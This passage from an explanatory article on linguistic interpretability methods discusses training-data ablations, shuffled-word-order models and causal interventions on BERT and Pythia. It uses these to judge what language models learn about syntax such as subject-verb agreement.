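The noun counter scores 95 percent overall but 50 percent on the only sentences that require it to find the subject. Averaging over all sentences can also make a large difference between two models look small. If a shuffled model scores 95 percent overall and a natural model 99 percent, and both get all the one-noun sentences right, they score 50 and 90 percent on the other sentences.

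The remedy is to report the difficult sentences separately and to include enough of them. With only 100 of them, a learner that guesses will score between 40 and 60 percent about 96 percent of the time, so a weak preference for the right answer would be hard to distinguish from guessing.

Papadimitriou and colleagues used a probe to tell subjects from objects at each layer of BERT. Its average accuracy was high at every layer, because in most sentences the nouns alone are enough to identify the subject. The difference between early and later layers appeared only when the researchers scored atypical nouns separately.

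Sentences with two nouns still don't exclude every shortcut. A learner that always matches the verb to the first noun would get all 1,000 sentences right. This method needs word order but no knowledge of subjects, and shuffling the training text would also keep a model from learning it. A shuffled model's failure on these sentences would therefore show that word order matters, but not that the natural model had learned structure. To distinguish this shortcut from learned structure, the test needs sentences in which another noun comes before the subject, like those that Hobbs and McCoy used.

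### Did another stage of training put it back?

Fine-tuning on ordinary sentences can teach a model word order, as it did for the shuffled model on PAWS, but it recovered much less of the loss on the harder tasks in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*.

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing the model before fine-tuning, or by altering the fine-tuning examples in the same way as the pretraining text. If they alter both, however, a drop in the score could come from either stage. Sinha and colleagues therefore trained models with each combination of normal and shuffled text in pretraining and fine-tuning.

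A model may also have learned the removed information in an earlier training stage. This probably explains why "okay" still worked as a cue after its removal from Olmo's mid-training text. Only training from scratch can show what a model learns without the information.

### Was the test input just unfamiliar?

A model trained on shuffled text may fail on normal sentences because they are unfamiliar. The opposite mismatch arises when researchers train a model on normal input and remove something only at test time. To avoid this second mismatch, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* proposes deleting the same inputs from the training and test data and training a new model from random initialization.

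*Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* (Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared removing a source of information only in testing with removing it in both training and testing. The model translates videos of American Sign Language into English. Signers use their hands, face and body at the same time, so researchers can remove one source of information by greying out part of the picture. Some distinctions depend on a single source. For example, "Are you ready?" differs from "You are ready" only in the signer's raised eyebrows.

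The test had 1,275 pairs of English translations, each matched with a video. One translation was correct and the other differed in one detail, such as "The movie starts at 7" and "The movie starts at 8". The model passed if it assigned the correct one a higher probability, averaged over tokens.

The researchers first masked parts of the test videos without retraining the model. They then trained one new version on videos without the face and another on videos showing only the hands, and tested each on videos masked in the same way. The table gives percent accuracy on some of these tests.

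| Test | Full video | No face, test only | No face, training and test | Hands only, test only | Hands only, training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 87 | 77 | 76 | 75 | 73 |
| Fingerspelled words | 78 | 72 | 74 | 68 | 64 |
| Questions with "who", "when" and so on | 75 | 76 | 54 | 72 | 63 |
| Negative sentences | 80 | 77 | 81 | 71 | 76 |
| "If" sentences, signed with hands and face | 70 | 70 | 89 | 72 | 61 |
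| "If" sentences, signed without the hand sign | 68 | 70 | 72 | 76 | 46 |
| Yes-or-no questions, signed by eyebrows alone | 9 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 4 |

If unfamiliar input had caused the drops, training on masked videos should have raised the scores. Averaged over all 11 groups of test pairs, this training raised scores by about 1 point when the face was hidden and lowered them by about 4 points when only the hands were visible. Karabüklü and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between training and testing doesn't explain their results.

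The evidence covers only removals that did fairly little harm. Masking the hands at test time lowered accuracy the most, from 87 to 61 percent on numbers and from 78 to 49 percent on fingerspelled words. The researchers didn't train a model without the hands, so unfamiliar input might still explain part of those drops.

Retraining also changed some scores a lot, in both directions. Accuracy on questions with words like "who" hardly changed when the researchers masked the face only during testing, but it fell to 54 percent when the model also trained without faces. If this isn't chance, faces may help a model learn these questions even though it doesn't need them to answer. The rise to 89 percent on "if" sentences may have come from the model favouring "if" in general, since the correct translation in every one of these pairs has "if" and the wrong one has "when".

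The finding may not carry over to shuffled text, because shuffling changes the context of every word, whereas greying out a face leaves the hands unchanged. The best remedy is to train one model on normal text and one on altered text, then test both on normal and altered sentences. If a model trained on shuffled text does badly on normal sentences but well on shuffled ones, it has probably learned something that it can't use when the word order is unfamiliar.

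### Would another training run give the same answer?

Two models trained on the same text can learn different rules if they start from different random weights or receive the sentences in a different order. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), accuracy on the first word of a new kind of question ranged from 17 to 90 percent across copies of one type of network.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 transformers on each version of a similar task. When 10 percent of the non-question sentences favoured the structural rule over the shortcut of moving the first auxiliary, some models scored near zero and the rest scored between 80 and 100 percent. Even when all of the non-question sentences favoured the structural rule, some models learned the shortcut.

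The split also depended on model size. With 90 percent of the sentences favouring the structural rule, most six-layer models scored 100 percent and a few scored zero. Three-layer models clustered around 70 percent, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. An ablation on three-layer models could therefore miss an effect that larger models would show.

Accuracy on sentences like those in the training data doesn't show which rule a run learned. Qin and colleagues found that this accuracy was stable from run to run, while accuracy on sentences that separate the two rules varied.

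Results from only a few runs can be misleading. Suppose that half of all runs learn the rule and score 100 percent, the other half score zero, and the ablation has no effect. With one run on each corpus, there is a one-in-four chance that the natural model succeeds and the altered one fails. With five runs on each, there is still a 17 percent chance that the natural models' average is at least 40 points higher. Researchers should therefore train many copies where they can and report each copy's score as well as the average.

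The inference also depends on how long the models are trained. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) divided the BLiMP pairs by whether the phrase containing the grammatical contrast had appeared in the training text. For five grammatical phenomena, success on unseen phrases came after a delay. If researchers stop two models after the same number of steps, slower learning can therefore look like a failure to learn. Testing several saved versions of each model shows whether the gap is still closing.

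### Why frontier models are hard to test this way

Almost all training-data ablations use models far smaller than the most capable ones of their time, mainly because of cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released, such as GPT-4.5. That was roughly a tenth of its spending on computing for research and development. An experiment with five runs on each of two corpora would need ten full training runs, nine more than the company would already have done.

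Outside researchers also lack the training text. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Without the text, researchers can't filter it or check whether a later stage of training restored what a filter removed.

Filter errors would be a problem even for a company with the text and the money. Qwen2.5 trained on about 3,000 times as many tokens as Sindlinger and colleagues' largest model, so a filter with the same recall could miss thousands of times as many examples.

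Researchers can study some of the assumptions in larger models with less compute than training from scratch would take. To measure how much chance affects the results, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models, gave their last attention layer and output layer new random weights, and trained them further on news mixed with multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When 10 percent of the text was multiple-choice questions, the scores of the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into one group near zero and another at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around 25 percent or higher.

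This method doesn't require pretraining a new model, but the layers it leaves unchanged were trained on the original text. Testing whether an ablation's result changes with model size therefore still requires training smaller models from scratch at several sizes.

### What is enough for a test and what a model uses

The hardest assumption to justify is that the natural model passes a test in the same way as the altered one. If a model trained without word order passes, the test doesn't require word order, but the natural model may still use it. Counting nouns and finding the subject give the same answer on 900 of the 1,000 sentences above. If those 900 were the whole test, a shuffled model could pass by counting nouns and a natural model by finding the subject, and they would get the same score.

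Sinha and colleagues relied on this assumption in 2021 when they concluded that the success of masked-word models "can largely be explained by" the models learning higher-order distributional statistics, which are complex patterns in how words occur together. Their experiment shows what is enough for the tasks, but their conclusion about how models trained on normal text succeed needs further evidence.

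The assumption has some support, because natural text contains all the co-occurrence patterns that shuffled text does. A model trained on natural text can therefore learn them too, and they may be easier to learn than grammar. But it can also learn from word order, which is more reliable when the words alone are misleading. The model trained on natural text scored much higher on agreement in Wikipedia sentences, which shows that it had learned something extra, but not whether it used this knowledge to judge film reviews.

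In Zhao and colleagues' study of word analogies, the shuffled models may have succeeded because the tasks don't need word order or because the models don't rely on it much. An ablation can support the first explanation without supporting the second. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction for methods that divide the credit for a prediction among a model's inputs. When inputs are correlated, an explanation can describe what the model uses or what is informative in the data, and the right choice depends on the purpose. A training-data ablation mainly shows what is informative in the data.

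Changing the test sentences gives some evidence about the model trained on natural text itself. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, BERT was tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another. It lost about three times as many points when the test sentences were shuffled as Sinha and colleagues' model lost from having no ordered sentences at any stage. A model trained with word order therefore seems to rely on it more than the task requires, although some of BERT's loss may come from unfamiliar input.

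Papadimitriou and colleagues avoided scrambled input by swapping subjects and objects, as in "the onion chopped the chef". Although the swap keeps the same words, a probe on BERT's later layers could usually tell which noun was now the subject. When the researchers instead trained and tested probes on sentences whose words had moved by up to two places, accuracy on atypical nouns was close to chance. BERT therefore represents precise word order, though a probe can't show that the model uses this information.

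### Intervening on the natural model

Researchers can test what a model uses by changing one part of its internal representation and seeing whether its predictions change. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, using sentences like "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The right word is "is", because the verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love" and agrees with "skater".

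They trained a series of linear classifiers to tell whether a word was inside a relative clause. This gave eight directions in the space of representations. They then changed the representation *h* of the missing verb along those directions only:

*h*′ = *h*₀ ± 4 · Σ |*w* · *h*| *w*

Here *h*₀ is the part of the representation outside the eight directions, and each *w* is one of those directions, with length 1. The plus sign makes the verb look as if it is inside the relative clause, and the minus sign makes it look as if it is outside. If BERT uses this information as English grammar requires, the plus sign should make it more likely to choose "are", which agrees with "officers".

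Changing the information about relative clauses in the middle layers changed the predictions as grammar requires. The other layers also contained this information, but changing it didn't have the same effect, which confirms that a model can represent something without using it. In the standard-size BERT, directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked to a considerable extent on others. These results are direct evidence that a model trained on natural text uses structure for agreement, which a comparison with a model trained on shuffled text could not have provided.

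Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, looked for the components that carry a subject's number to its verb. They used Pythia, a family of next-word models trained on ordinary text, and pairs like "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet". They measured how strongly a model prefers the correct verb:

*G* = log [P(correct verb) / P(wrong verb)]

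In a model with one billion parameters, *G* averaged 3.48. The researchers then replaced the activity of a few components with its average over many sentences. This lowered *G* to 0.76, so the components accounted for (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78 percent, of the preference. Next, the researchers gave the same components the activity that a subject of the opposite grammatical number would have produced. *G* fell to −2.29, so the model now preferred the wrong verb. Changing the subject would have moved *G* to −3.48, so the components produced (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83 percent, of that change.

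These components were just 18 neurons and one attention head, a unit that moves information between positions. Ten of the neurons process the subject's number, the head carries it to the position before the verb, and the other eight influence the verb form. The components had similar effects in 80 sentences from Wikipedia.

The Pythia results are good evidence against noun counting. One sentence in every pair has two nouns that differ in number, and the model got both sentences right in 95 percent of pairs. But the subject is always the first noun in the constructed sentences, so a model that used the first noun could have the same components. Repeating the intervention on sentences that begin with another noun would help show whether the model uses the subject or the first noun.

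Yao and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that models with equal scores use the same method. Their model was already 99 percent accurate after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, when its performance depended mostly on two attention heads. By step 18,000, a different head had become the most important. If one model can do the same task through different components at different times, two models trained on different text may well use different components too.

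Models can also arrive at similar solutions. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three small transformers on the same artificial sequences. Their weights were almost unrelated, but each contained a three-dimensional representation that carried nearly the same information. Schiffman then studied six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and found that a single direction in each controlled subject-verb agreement. Reversing it made the models produce verbs of the wrong number when generating text. However, all six had trained on text in normal order, so the result doesn't show whether a model trained on shuffled text would develop the same solution. It also doesn't show how a model identifies the noun that the verb should agree with.

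Interventions can damage more than researchers intend, just as filters can. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) reports an attempt to remove internal features associated with grammatical errors. This raised the probability of ungrammatical sentences more than removing random features did, but it often affected grammatical sentences about as much. A convincing intervention therefore needs a control of the same size and evidence that unrelated predictions stay the same.

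Researchers could test the 2021 conclusion by taking a natural model fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence follows from another, removing the directions that distinguish subjects from objects, and comparing the loss in accuracy with the loss from removing random directions. If accuracy fell more than it did with random directions, the natural model would be using information that the shuffled model largely does without. If it didn't, the model might still have the same information elsewhere, so the researchers would also need to check that it could no longer distinguish "the chef chopped the onion" from "the onion chopped the chef".
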